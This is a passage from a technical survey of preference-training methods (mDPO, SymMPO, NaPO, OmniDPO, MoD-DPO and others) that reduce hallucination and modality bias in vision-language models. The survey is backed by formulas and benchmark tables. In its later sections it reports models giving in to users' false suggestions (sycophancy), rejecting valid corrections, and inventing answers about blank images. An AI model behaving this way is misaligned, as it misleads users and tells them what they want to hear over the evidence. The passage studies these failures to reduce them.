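The DPO loss can fall even if the model ignores the image. Wang and colleagues, who developed mDPO, a modified version of DPO, call this problem unconditional preference. The model learns to favour certain wording regardless of the image. If denials are usually the preferred answers in its training data, it may learn to output "nobody is riding the motorcycle" even when somebody is.

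### Training with the images removed

Wang and colleagues trained Bunny-v1.0-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, on 10,000 preference pairs from the data used to train Silkie, once with the images and once without them. On MMHalBench, which includes images with its questions, the model trained without images scored about as well as the other, or slightly better. Both models could still use images because of their earlier training, but whatever DPO added could be learned from the text alone. Plain DPO also did not improve steadily as Wang and colleagues increased the number of pairs.

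In *Modality-Fair Preference Optimization for Trustworthy MLLM Alignment*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) took LLaVA-1.5 after preference training on answers and tested it on 100 images, with and without heavy noise. Its performance differed by only 9% between the clean and noisy versions. The sample is small, and general knowledge may have been enough to answer some of the questions, but a model that relied on the images should have lost more performance.

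A formula in *PEA-DPO* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows why the loss allows this. It splits the model's preference for the chosen answer into a part that exists without the image and a part that the image adds:

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m,q)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid m,q)} = \underbrace{\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid q)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid q)}}_{\text{text part}} + \underbrace{\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m,q)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid q)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid m,q)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid q)}}_{\text{image part}}$$

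DPO increases the margin between the preferred and rejected responses relative to the reference model, whether that margin comes from the text or the image. A margin of 5 could be 5 from the text and 0 from the image, or 1 from the text and 4 from the image. The text part is probably easier to increase, since the same wording habit can work across thousands of pairs, while the image part requires the model to check each picture. Reward models trained on such pairs can also learn to rely on wording instead of the image.

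### The three terms of mDPO

mDPO keeps the DPO loss and adds two terms. The image term compares the same chosen answer under two images, the original m and a damaged version m′:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid m,q)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m',q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid m',q)}\right)$$

Wang and colleagues use a random crop covering less than 20% of the original image as m′. The question and answer are the same on both sides of the comparison, so the model can lower this loss only by using the image.

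In the earlier example with the parked motorcycle, β was 0.1 and the log-ratios were +2 for the chosen answer and −3 for the rejected one, which gave a DPO loss of 0.47. Suppose the crop shows only a patch of pavement, and the chosen answer's log-ratio is also +2 there. Training has then raised the probability of this answer by the same factor for both pictures. The DPO loss is still 0.47, but the image term is −log σ(0), or 0.69, the same as before training. If the log-ratio under the crop were −3 instead, the image term would also be 0.47.

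The image term measures change from the reference model, so a model that already used images well also starts at a loss of 0.69. To lower the loss, the model has to depend on the image more than it did before.

The anchor term addresses the tendency of DPO to make the chosen answer less likely:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid m,q)} - \delta\right)$$

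With δ at its default of 0, a log-ratio of +2 gives an anchor loss of 0.60. If the log-ratios were −1 and −6 instead, the DPO loss would still be 0.47, but the anchor loss would rise to 0.74. The total mDPO loss is the unweighted sum of the three terms.

### What mDPO gains and what it costs

Most studies of these methods use the same three benchmarks. MMHalBench has 96 questions of eight types, each about a different image. GPT-4 grades the answers from 0 to 6, and an answer below 3 counts as a hallucination. For Object HalBench, models describe 300 images in detail, and the hallucination rate is either the share of descriptions that mention at least one absent object or the share of all mentioned objects that are absent. AMBER has a description task with 1,004 images, whose annotations are also used to measure coverage, the share of the objects in an image that a description mentions. It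 also has a separate set of more than 14,000 yes/no questions.

Wang and colleagues trained Bunny and LLaVA-1.5-7B with DPO and with mDPO on the same 10,000 preference pairs. All figures except the MMHalBench score are percentages. Higher is better for that score and for coverage, and lower is better for the rest.

| Model | MMHalBench score | MMHalBench hallucinations | Object HalBench descriptions with hallucinations | AMBER descriptions with hallucinations | AMBER coverage |
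|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny-3B | 2.11 | 58 | 43.0 | 64.9 | 75.6 |
| with DPO | 2.28 | 56 | 44.3 | 58.9 | 74.1 |
| with mDPO | 2.96 | 42 | 27.0 | 37.7 | 67.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 2.19 | 57 | 54.7 | 34.7 | 51.8 |
| with DPO | 2.14 | 65 | 49.0 | 34.5 | 55.1 |
| with mDPO | 2.39 | 54 | 35.7 | 24.5 | 52.4 |

Bunny's hallucination rate on MMHalBench fell from 56% with DPO to 42% with mDPO, a difference of about 13 questions. Domain experts also compared the two models' answers and rated mDPO's as equal or better on 89% of the questions.

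About half of Bunny's gain in MMHalBench score came from one type of question, in which the user assumes something false about the image, like the question about the rider of the parked motorcycle. A model that ignores the image cannot notice the false assumption. The average score on these questions rose from 1.50 with DPO to 4.17 with mDPO. The average on questions about the attributes of objects fell slightly, from 3.25 to 3.08, and Bunny had scored 3.92 on them before preference training. Each type has only a dozen questions, so small differences mean little.

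With mDPO, Bunny's coverage on AMBER fell from 74.1% to 67.4%. Wang and colleagues consider this loss minor compared with the drop in hallucination, although for some users omissions matter more than invented details. LLaVA's coverage also fell relative to DPO but stayed slightly above its original level, so mDPO does not always make a model's descriptions less complete than they were before training.

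The image term reduced hallucination more than the anchor did. On MMHalBench, adding only the anchor to DPO lowered Bunny's hallucination rate by three percentage points, to 53%, while adding only the image term lowered it by eight, to 48%. Adding both lowered it by 14 points.

### Whether the image term is mathematically valid

The image term looks like DPO with the roles of answer and image exchanged, but the derivation of DPO does not support the exchange. As Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, point out, the partition function depends on the image, so a comparison between m and m′ leaves a remainder:

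$$c = \beta \log Z(m,q) - \beta \log Z(m',q)$$

If u is the difference between the two scaled log-ratios in the image term, the Bradley-Terry model gives the loss −log σ(u + c). mDPO uses −log σ(u), which amounts to setting c to zero for every pair of images.

Liu and colleagues also work out what the omission does to training. The remainder c does not depend on the parameters under training, so it has no gradient of its own. The gradients of the two losses are

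$$-\sigma(-(u+c))\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial \theta} \quad\text{and}\quad -\sigma(-u)\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial \theta}$$

For any one pair, both point in the same direction and differ only in size. At the start of training, u is zero, so mDPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5. The correct weight would be about 0.12 if c were 2 and about 0.88 if c were −2. A positive c means that the reference model already tends to give better answers with the full image than with the damaged one, so the pair needs less correction. mDPO therefore gives too much weight to pairs with a positive c and too little to pairs with a negative c.

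Symmetric multimodal preference optimization (SymMPO) compares rewards only between two answers to the same image, so the partition function cancels. For each image, it finds the most similar other image in the dataset according to CLIP, and a pipeline of language models writes a good answer to the same question for that image too. For example, one photograph might show an empty motorcycle and the other a similar motorcycle with a woman on it. The model should prefer "nobody is riding it" for the first photograph and "a woman is riding it" for the second.

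Under this arrangement, the model also gains nothing from preferring one answer regardless of the image. If it favours "nobody" by the same margin M for both photographs, the combined loss is −log σ(M) − log σ(−M). This is smallest at M = 0, where it equals 1.39, and a margin of 0.5 in either direction raises it to 1.45. The loss can only fall below 1.39 if the model prefers different answers for different photographs.

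SymMPO keeps the DPO loss and an anchor, and adds a small penalty when the margins for the two images differ in size. Liu and colleagues compared it with DPO and mDPO using the same 21,400 image-question pairs and training settings. The table shows percentages, and lower is better in the two hallucination columns.

| Model | Object HalBench descriptions with hallucinations | MMHalBench hallucinations | AMBER yes/no accuracy | HallusionBench accuracy |
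|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 56.5 | 56.2 | 71.8 | 41.7 |
| with DPO | 12.9 | 49.0 | 71.3 | 40.2 |
| with mDPO | 19.9 | 50.0 | 80.6 | 42.8 |
| with SymMPO | 19.5 | 42.7 | 82.6 | 44.3 |

SymMPO beat mDPO on every measure here, and also did so with the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, but its advantage is modest. Switching from DPO to mDPO raised the score on AMBER's yes/no questions by more than nine points, while switching from mDPO to SymMPO raised it by two. The comparison cannot show that the partition function caused the difference, because SymMPO also learns from an additional correct answer for each second image, which mDPO does not use. Without the loss that compares the paired answers, SymMPO still reached 81.7% on the AMBER questions, but its hallucination rate on MMHalBench rose to 50.0%.

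Plain DPO was clearly best on Object HalBench for both model sizes. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because the captions their training answers were based on had too little fine detail. That explanation is incomplete, since DPO learned from the same captions. Object HalBench does not penalize omissions, so the DPO models may have scored better by mentioning fewer objects.

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) make the partition function cancel in a different way in *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*. They give the model both images at once and add an instruction to answer about the first or the second, so the chosen and rejected answers share one context. Since users normally send a single image, a further loss transfers what the model learns from the two-image comparison to its single-image answers, but only where the two-image preference is correct and more confident than the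 single-image one.

The image term does not have to be derived from Bradley-Terry. The final version of PEA-DPO has no reference model and only requires the chosen answer's average log-probability per token to be higher by a fixed margin with the full image than with the damaged one. This loss has no partition function and has to be justified by its results. Given the size of the gains from mDPO, the objection looks mathematically correct but fairly unimportant in practice.

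### Choosing the rejected image

The choice of damaged image has a larger measured effect. In the mDPO experiments on Bunny, replacing the small crop with an unrelated random image raised the share of Object HalBench descriptions with hallucinations from 27.0% to 40.7%, close to DPO's 44.3%. An unrelated image is too easy to distinguish from the original, so the model can satisfy the loss without using the image's details.

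*CHiP* (Fu, Huangfu et al., 2025) found the same pattern with LLaVA-1.6-7B. Moderate noise over the whole image worked best, with hallucinations in 4.9% of Object HalBench descriptions, followed by cropping at 5.8%. Black images gave 9.4% and random images 10.9%. Leaving out the image term gave 9.2%, so a badly chosen rejected image can be worse than none. Very light noise worked less well than moderate noise, probably because the noisy image still supported the chosen answer.

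Later methods try to damage only what matters for the answer:

- Jiang and colleagues' modality-fair preference optimization (MFPO) picks important words from the chosen answer, locates the matching regions with an image segmentation model and adds noise there.
- Feng and colleagues make several randomly masked copies of an image and keep the one that CLIP rates as least similar to the original.
- Deng and colleagues have an image editor change one detail, such as an object's colour, and leave the rest of the scene intact.

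The last approach uses edited images because a rejected image that comes from a search or an image generator may differ from the original in lighting, background or style, and the model can learn to detect those differences instead of the detail in question. Deng and colleagues made 19,453 edited examples, of which more than half change attributes and only 828 change relations between objects. They report that the edited images improved other preference methods as well as their own, which suggests that better images help whether or not the partition function cancels.

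Much of MFPO's apparent advantage over DPO on AMBER may come from its training data. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, MFPO lowered the share of AMBER descriptions with hallucinations from 36.4% to 22.5% and raised coverage from 51.0% to 55.7%. Jiang and colleagues list 34.5% for plain DPO and 24.5% for mDPO, but these figures match those Wang and colleagues obtained with other training data, whereas MFPO used human corrections from RLHF-V. *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) later reported 22.9% for the same model trained with plain DPO on the RLHF-V data. The dataset is a harder explanation to support on MMHalBench, where MFPO's hallucination rate was 49%, compared with 60% for DPO in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

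### Preferences about words and evidence

An image term trains the model to use the image, but doesn't identify which words in the answer were wrong. CHiP combines the image term with preferences at three levels of text. It applies the DPO loss to the whole answer, applies it again with extra weight on the segments that differ between the chosen and rejected answers, and adds a term that controls how far the model departs from the reference model at each token.

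With LLaVA-1.6-7B and about 5,000 RLHF-V pairs, the two additions helped about equally on their own and most in combination. Plain DPO left hallucinations in 11.0% of Object HalBench descriptions. Adding only the image term reduced this to 9.8%, adding only the finer text preferences reduced it to 9.2%, and the full method reduced it to 4.9%. Scores on general benchmarks such as MMMU hardly changed, but coverage on AMBER fell from 61.0% to 57.8%.

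UE-DPO, an uncertainty-aware method from Zhang and colleagues, changes how much each token counts in the DPO loss rather than adding an image term. The method blurs the image and records the token the model then predicts, which is mostly a guess from the preceding text. It then restores the clear image and checks whether the model still gives that guess a higher probability than the correct token. If so, the model has probably failed to use the visual evidence. Suppose a photograph shows men on a quay with ships behind them, and the model recognizes the men but not the ships. UE-DPO gives extra weight to "ships", whereas earlier methods gave it to words that already depended on the image, such as "men". In rejected answers, UE-DPO reduces the penalty on image-dependent words the model is unsure about, because a wrong answer can still contain correct observations.

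When LLaVA-1.5-7B was trained on RLHF-V, its MMHalBench hallucination rate was 60% with plain DPO and 48% with UE-DPO. With a larger set of 16,000 pairs from RLAIF-V, the rates were 38% and 37%. Changing the data improved plain DPO more than changing the loss did, and the new loss made little difference on the larger set.

In *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies*, Zou, Deng and colleagues (2026) observe that models often attend to the right part of an image and still answer wrongly. When they enlarged the regions that LLaVA-1.5 attended to, its accuracy on TextVQA, a test of reading text in photographs, rose from 49.3% to 58.1% without any training. To use this effect in training, their method, oriented pickup preference optimization (OPPO), makes an enlarged and a noisy version of each image. It trains the model to give the chosen answer the highest log-ratio with the enlarged version, a lower one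 with the original and the lowest with the noisy one. It also includes segment and token terms similar to CHiP's.

Selecting the right region accounts for only part of OPPO's gain. With LLaVA-NeXT (also called LLaVA-1.6), OPPO reduced the share of Object HalBench descriptions containing hallucinations from 11.3% to 4.3%. When Zou and colleagues deliberately enlarged the wrong regions, the rate was 7.5%, still lower than mDPO's 8.7%.

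### Results on newer models

LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023 and hallucinated so often that almost any method could improve it. The table below gives results for three newer models: LLaVA-1.6-7B (tested by Fu and colleagues), Qwen2.5-VL-3B (Zhang and colleagues) and Qwen2.5-VL-7B (Zou and colleagues). All figures are percentages, and lower is better for every measure except coverage. The studies used different data and settings, so results should be compared only within a model.

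| Model | Object HalBench descriptions with hallucinations | MMHalBench hallucinations | AMBER descriptions with hallucinations | AMBER coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 14.1 | 42.7 | 48.6 | 61.0 |
| with DPO | 11.0 | 43.8 | 38.9 | 61.0 |
| with CHiP | 4.9 | 39.6 | 24.5 | 57.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 43.2 | 49 | 44.4 | not reported |
| with DPO | 30.6 | 52 | 22.6 | not reported |
| with UE-DPO | 16.7 | 41 | 14.7 | not reported |
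| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 40.7 | 27.5 | 21.1 | 54.6 |
| with DPO | 38.5 | 27.0 | 20.5 | 54.9 |
| with mDPO | 39.2 | 27.2 | 20.8 | 54.7 |
| with CHiP | 37.2 | 26.5 | 20.3 | 54.8 |
| with OPPO | 35.8 | 25.4 | 19.2 | 55.8 |

The benefit of image terms carries over to LLaVA-1.6. MFPO also reduced that model's hallucination rate on AMBER from 50.2% to 18.7%, while coverage fell by about three points. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the gains nearly disappear. mDPO was slightly worse than plain DPO on all four measures, and OPPO's advantage over the untrained model on MMHalBench amounts to about two questions. OPPO's gain on Object HalBench was larger, at almost five points, and coverage rose slightly.

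Qwen2.5-VL-3B improved much more, but its training method had no image term. The smaller model had more room to improve on AMBER and MMHalBench, and the training settings also differed. Zhang and colleagues used a β of 0.1, while Zou and colleagues used 0.5 and a much lower learning rate, both of which keep a model closer to its reference. The latter settings still changed LLaVA-NeXT considerably. Stronger training might help Qwen2.5-VL-7B, or its earlier training may already have taught it most of what these preference pairs contain.

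Some of the 3-billion-parameter model's improvement comes from more cautious answers. Its accuracy on AMBER's yes/no questions fell from 90.0% to 86.2% with DPO and to 85.1% with UE-DPO. Zhang and colleagues explain that the model answered "yes" less often, so it invented fewer objects but also denied more real ones. Without a figure for coverage, it is unclear how many more real objects its descriptions leave out after training.

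Reading text in images suffered more. Zou and colleagues tested the methods on KIE-HVQA, where a model has to extract information from images of text, which depends on seeing small details. Accuracy fell from 43.5% before preference training to 29.0% with DPO. It also fell to 27.8% with mDPO, 28.4% with CHiP and 31.6% with OPPO, which all have an explicit image term. They suspect that the test's long instructions are part of the reason, because preference training may have weakened the model's ability to follow them.

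Hallucination rates can also fall while the balance between image and text gets worse. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on conflicting evidence, presented partly as text and partly as a picture of a written passage. Plain DPO on 1,834 pairs made the model follow misleading pictures less often overall. But when the picture came before the text, the training increased the model's already strong preference for the text.

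## Over-reliance on one input or on the user's word

A model that describes a polar bear in a photograph as brown has hallucinated, and several faults can cause this. The model may have ignored the photograph and relied on the general knowledge that most bears are brown, which is modality bias. It may have agreed with a user who said the bear looked brown, despite the evidence in the photograph, which is sycophancy. Or it may have used the photograph but misread it, perhaps because evening light made the white fur look darker.

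In *Debiasing Multimodal Large Language Models via Noise-Aware Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) use the polar bear as an example of language bias, a modality bias in which a model relies on text and prior knowledge. They also describe the reverse, vision bias, in which a model concentrates on the image at the expense of the question. When asked whether a house is on the left, such a model answers correctly and then adds unrequested details of the scene.

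### Telling the faults apart

More than one fault can lead a model to answer "brown". A tester can identify the fault by changing one input at a time and checking whether the answer changes. The table shows the expected results for models that each have only one of the faults, when the user has remarked that the bear looks brown.

| Change | Modality bias | Sycophancy | Misread image |
|---|---|---|---|
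| Remove the user's remark | "brown" | "white" | "brown" |
| Have the user suggest "black" instead | "brown" | "black" | "brown" |
| Use a clearer photograph of the bear | "brown" | "brown" | "white" |

Sycophancy can look like modality bias because the user's remark is also text. The second row distinguishes the two because a sycophantic answer changes to match what the user suggests, while an answer from general knowledge stays the same.

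Modality bias can also exist without hallucination. If the photograph shows a brown bear, a model that ignores the image still correctly answers "brown". A test that counts only wrong answers will miss such cases, so a low hallucination rate does not prove that a model uses its images.

### What models do when image and text disagree

Researchers can measure modality bias directly by giving a model two inputs that support different answers. *Evaluating and Steering Modality Preferences in Multi-modal LLMs* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces MC², a benchmark of 2,000 such conflicts. In one example, the photograph shows zebras, the accompanying text describes two wildebeests, and the question asks which animal is shown. Language models wrote the conflicting texts, and three people checked each example.

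A model might follow the text simply because it cannot recognize the zebras. To rule this out, the researchers kept only examples that two weak models could answer from either input alone. All the models they tested then scored over 95% when given just the image or just the text. Each question offers two options, and the model answers it twice with the options in different orders. If it picks different answers, the example does not count. With S_vision as the share of answers that follow the image and S_text as the share that follow the text, the measure is

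$$\text{vision ratio} = \frac{S_{\text{vision}}}{S_{\text{vision}} + S_{\text{text}}}$$

A ratio above 50% means that the model usually follows the image.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Vision ratio (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 7 | 13.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 7 | 26.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 72 | 30.1 |
| InternVL3 | 9 | 41.2 |
| InternVL3 | 14 | 55.0 |
| InternVL3 | 78 | 81.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 7 | 59.6 |
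| Qwen2.5-VL | 72 | 78.6 |

Most of the models preferred text. Larger models followed the image more often in all five families compared by size, but family could matter more than size. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL followed the image about twice as often as the 72-billion-parameter LLaVA-OneVision. Since the models have similar architectures, Zhang and colleagues suspected that training data explained much of the difference. When they fine-tuned three models against the models' original preferences, the preferences shifted further as the share of conflicting examples grew.

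Instructions also help. When told to rely on the image, Qwen2-VL-7B gave the image-based answer in 32.3% of cases, up from 15.3%. Adding a vector to the model's internal representations raised the figure to 48.1% without retraining.

Across only ten models, the vision ratio correlated very strongly (0.964) with average accuracy on standard image benchmarks. With so few models, and because larger and newer models tend to do better on both measures, the correlation does not show that following images more often makes a model more accurate.

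MC² also tests only conflicts with text in the prompt. A model might follow a photograph over a false caption and still call a polar bear brown when there is no caption and the photograph is unclear. A higher ratio is also not always better. If a user uploads an old photograph of a shop with a note about its new opening hours, the model should follow the note.

### Training against answers made without the image

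In noise-aware preference optimization (NaPO), Zhang, Tang and colleagues deliberately produce biased answers and use them as rejected answers in preference training. To get a language-biased answer, they mask the image and have the model answer from the question alone. To get a vision-biased answer, they mask the question, so the model describes the picture without regard to the user's request. They add both kinds to the RLAIF-V data and keep the original chosen and rejected answers.

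Some of these "biased" answers are correct by luck. For example, the model still answers "brown" when a photograph of a brown bear is masked, so the dataset labels a correct answer as rejected. Ordinary DPO handles these labeling errors badly because it trains hardest on the pairs where the model's ranking differs most from the label.

NaPO therefore changes the loss. If p is the probability that the model currently implies for the chosen answer being better (the σ(...) in the DPO loss), the new loss is

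$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NaPO}} = \frac{1 - p^{k}}{k}, \qquad 0 < k \le 1$$

As k approaches zero, NaPO's loss becomes the DPO loss, −log p. At k = 1 it is 1 − p, which is much less sensitive to wrong labels but slows learning. Each pair's weight is 1 − p in DPO and p^k(1 − p) in NaPO. For a pair with p = 0.1, where the model strongly prefers the answer labelled as rejected, DPO's weight is 0.90, while NaPO's is 0.28 with k = 0.5 and 0.09 with k = 1. Because NaPO cannot distinguish wrong labels from model errors, it also learns less from correctly labelled pairs that are difficult for the model.

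The value of k changes during training. The researchers inspected 100 generated answers by hand and found that the mislabelled ones usually had smaller margins between the chosen and rejected answers. They set k = 1 − σ(αψ), where ψ is the average margin in the current batch and α is a scaling factor. When the average margin is zero, k is 0.5, and as the margin grows, the loss moves closer to DPO. The three types of pair also get weights in proportion to their margins.

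The table compares NaPO with DPO and with mDPO, which contrasts intact and damaged images, as described in the previous section. VLind-Bench scores language priors and commonsense bias separately, and higher is better for both. The last column shows the percentage of Object HalBench descriptions that contain hallucinations, so lower is better.

| Model | VLind-Bench: language priors | VLind-Bench: commonsense bias | Descriptions with hallucinations |
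|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 53.6 |
| with DPO | 25.4 | 39.4 | 32.0 |
| with mDPO | 0.4 | 0.3 | 35.3 |
| with NaPO | 44.0 | 58.9 | 25.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 20.9 | 31.5 | 53.3 |
| with DPO | 21.2 | 37.1 | 25.8 |
| with mDPO | 16.9 | 32.8 | 30.3 |
| with NaPO | 25.1 | 42.1 | 23.7 |

mDPO sharply reduced hallucination in the 7-billion-parameter model but hardly changed its bias scores, which supports treating the two as separate problems. However, the scores of exactly zero are suspicious, since even a guessing model should get some questions right. LLaVA may have given the same answer to every question, in which case part of the gain with DPO and NaPO came from breaking that habit. The 13-billion-parameter model started from a more normal score and improved much less, although it also trained for one pass over the data instead of four.

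Both the new data and the new loss contributed. With plain DPO on the extended dataset, the smaller model scored 32.2 for language priors and 43.4 for commonsense bias, between the results for DPO on the original data and for NaPO. When Zhang and colleagues cut the extended dataset to the size of the original, the scores were still 40.9 and 51.3, so the quantity of data does not explain the improvement.

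### Audio and video together

When a model processes sound as well as images, it can also mistake one kind of evidence for another. Asked whether people were speaking in a video, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B said they were, although the soundtrack contained only a bus engine and a car horn. It probably inferred speech from seeing people. *OMNIDPO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports this example and presents a preference method for such errors.

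OmniDPO gets its chosen answers from a vision model given a video and a written description of its soundtrack, and its rejected answers from the same model without the description. For a music video, the chosen answer might be that a band is singing, and the rejected one that it is posing silently. After two annotators checked the results, the dataset contained 9,141 pairs from 1,076 videos.

OmniDPO adds two terms to the DPO loss, which apply mDPO's image comparison to noisy video and noisy audio. AVHBench tests whether sounds lead a model to report things that are not visible, and whether images lead it to report sounds that are absent. OmniDPO raised Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's accuracy from 74.1% to 84.4% on the video questions and from 67.6% to 77.5% on the sound questions, while DPO on the answers alone reached 71.7% and 68.7%. Part of the gain came from answering "yes" less often, since the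 share of "yes" answers to the video questions fell from 64.4% to 44.3%.

Training with only one of the two new terms could damage the model's use of the other input. On CMM, another hallucination test, the model correctly denied absent things in 90.5% of the questions that combine video, audio and text. This fell to 66.0% with only the video term, but with both terms, as in OmniDPO, it rose to 94.5%. A model can therefore learn to use video more by neglecting sound.

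Chaubey, Pang and Soleymani (2026), in *MoD-DPO*, address this interference directly. For a question about the video, noise in the audio should not change the answer, but noise in the video should. They call these properties invariance and sensitivity. With a for the audio, v for the video, q for the question, and a′ and v′ for the noisy versions, training maximizes

$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}[r] &- \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid a,v,q)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid a,v,q)\big)\\ &- \beta_{\mathrm{inv}}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid a,v,q)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid a',v,q)\big)\\ &+ \beta_{\mathrm{sens}}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid a,v,q)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid a,v',q)\big)\end{aligned}$$

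The first line is the usual RLHF objective. For a question about what the video shows, the second line penalizes the model if noise in the audio changes its answers, and the third rewards it if noise in the video changes them. For a question about sound, the second line applies to noise in the video and the third to noise in the audio.

As in DPO, but unlike in mDPO's image term, the partition function cancels, which leaves a loss on pairs of answers. If D(a, v) is the log-probability of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, the loss is −log σ(u), with

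$$u = \tau D_\theta(a,v) - \beta D_{\mathrm{ref}}(a,v) - \beta_{\mathrm{inv}} D_\theta(a',v) + \beta_{\mathrm{sens}} D_\theta(a,v')$$

and τ = β + β_inv − β_sens. The method treats the results for the noisy inputs as fixed numbers within each training step, so they change only how much weight a pair gets. The chosen settings are β = 0.1, β_inv = 0.02 and β_sens = 0.05.

Suppose D is 4 at the start of training, with or without noise in the audio or video. Then u is 0 and the pair has a weight of 0.50. If noise in the video instead changes D to −4, meaning the model would choose the wrong answer, u is −0.4 and the weight rises to 0.60. Training therefore gives more weight to pairs where the model's answer depends on the relevant evidence.

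A version called MoD-DPO++ also discourages guessing from the text alone. It measures how strongly the frozen reference model prefers the chosen answer when given only the question, and subtracts 0.05 times this preference from u. The trained model then has to prefer the chosen answer by more than the wording of the question would suggest.

The training data contain 18,112 preference pairs from 10,854 videos. The rejected answers rely on the wrong input, for example by reporting a sound because its source is visible. Many examples combine the picture from one clip with the sound from another, so the model cannot infer one from the other. The table gives Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's accuracy on AVHBench in percent. In the matching task, the model judges whether picture and sound belong together.

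| Model | Questions about video | Questions about sound | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 84.2 | 77.4 | 54.7 |
| with DPO | 84.4 | 79.7 | 59.3 |
| with OmniDPO | 85.3 | 80.8 | 61.5 |
| with MoD-DPO | 87.7 | 82.5 | 69.1 |
| with MoD-DPO++ | 88.2 | 83.4 | 69.7 |

Chaubey and colleagues found that OmniDPO improved on the original model by much less than its developers had reported. They retrained OmniDPO on their own data, which could explain some of the difference. But the original model also scored about ten points higher in their tests, so prompts or other test conditions must have differed too.

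The large gain in matching came mostly from reducing the original model's habit of almost always answering that a clip's picture and sound did not match. Because of this habit, the original model recognized only 9.8% of matching clips. MoD-DPO++ raised this to 43.3%, while accuracy on mismatched clips fell slightly, from 99.6% to 96.0%.

Averaged over the three tasks, either invariance or sensitivity alone gave 76 to 77%, and the two together gave 79.7%. The text penalty added less than a point and did little to reduce over-reliance on language, which was its purpose. On the CMM questions that test for this, MoD-DPO++ recognized 74.9% of the things that were present and correctly denied 83.8% of those that were absent, compared with 74.2% and 83.2% for the untrained model.

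Strict invariance would be a mistake for some questions. If a question is about a picture in which a dog is partly hidden, barking is still good evidence that a dog is nearby. Chaubey and colleagues therefore set the invariance weight below the sensitivity weight, and they leave helpful combinations of sound and vision to future work.

### Agreeing with the user

Li, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Have the Vision-Language Models Lost Confidence?*, created the MM-SY benchmark to measure sycophancy, with 1,500 questions about images in ten categories. The model first chooses one of four answers. If it is right, the user asks it to switch to a wrong answer, in a suggestive, polite or forceful tone. The sycophancy rate is the share of cases in which the model switches.

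LLaVA-1.5-7B gave in to the user 94.6% of the time. GPT-4V gave in about 31% of the time when the user was suggestive or polite, and 57% when the user was forceful. In both model families tested at two sizes, the larger model was more sycophantic on average. These models are old, so we can infer little about current ones from these rates, but the comparison of remedies is still useful.

A model can easily achieve a low sycophancy rate by ignoring everything the user says, so Li and colleagues also measured correction, the share of cases in which the model's first answer was wrong and it accepted the right answer from the user. They tried three remedies on LLaVA-1.5-7B: a prompt telling the model to be confident, supervised fine-tuning with 1,000 example conversations, and DPO with 10,000. The training examples showed the model both rejecting false suggestions and accepting valid corrections.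 In the table, all figures are percentages except the last column, which is the correction rate minus the sycophancy rate.

| Model | Accuracy of first answer | Sycophancy | Correction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 84.7 | 94.6 | 98.6 | 4.0 |
| with prompt | 84.7 | 86.8 | 88.2 | 1.4 |
| with fine-tuning | 88.1 | 25.4 | 42.1 | 16.7 |
| with DPO | 84.3 | 5.4 | 1.7 | −3.7 |

DPO reduced sycophancy the most, but it did so by making the model reject nearly every correction. A search over training settings did not fix this. Fine-tuning was the only remedy that made the model clearly more likely to accept a correction when the user was right than when the user was wrong.

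A correction rate of 100% is not the right target either. A model that misread the image the first time may have no good way to check the user's claim, and accepting it without checking would be sycophancy even when the user is right. In many cases the model should look at the image again or say that it is uncertain, but the benchmark only lets it choose between the old answer and the new one.

### When DPO removed the model's refusals

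A more recent experiment shows that preference training can make a model rely less on the image without changing its accuracy much. *To See or To Please* (Hong and Quan, 2026) tested nine open models on 1,000 questions each, once with the real image and once with a black one. When the image is black, a model should normally say that it cannot see anything. The "blind shortcut" rate is the share of questions for which it invents an answer instead.

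| Model | Accuracy with real image (%) | Blind shortcut rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 75.8 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 75.1 | 4.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 68.1 | 14.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 73.5 | 40.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 72.1 | 45.8 |
| Pixtral-12B | 66.9 | 91.0 |
| Molmo2-4B | 71.3 | 99.4 |

Molmo2-4B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B are almost equally accurate, yet their blind shortcut rates differ by more than 50 points. The Qwen3-VL models rarely invent answers. Hong and Quan suggest that this is due to better post-training, although other things also changed between the two Qwen generations.

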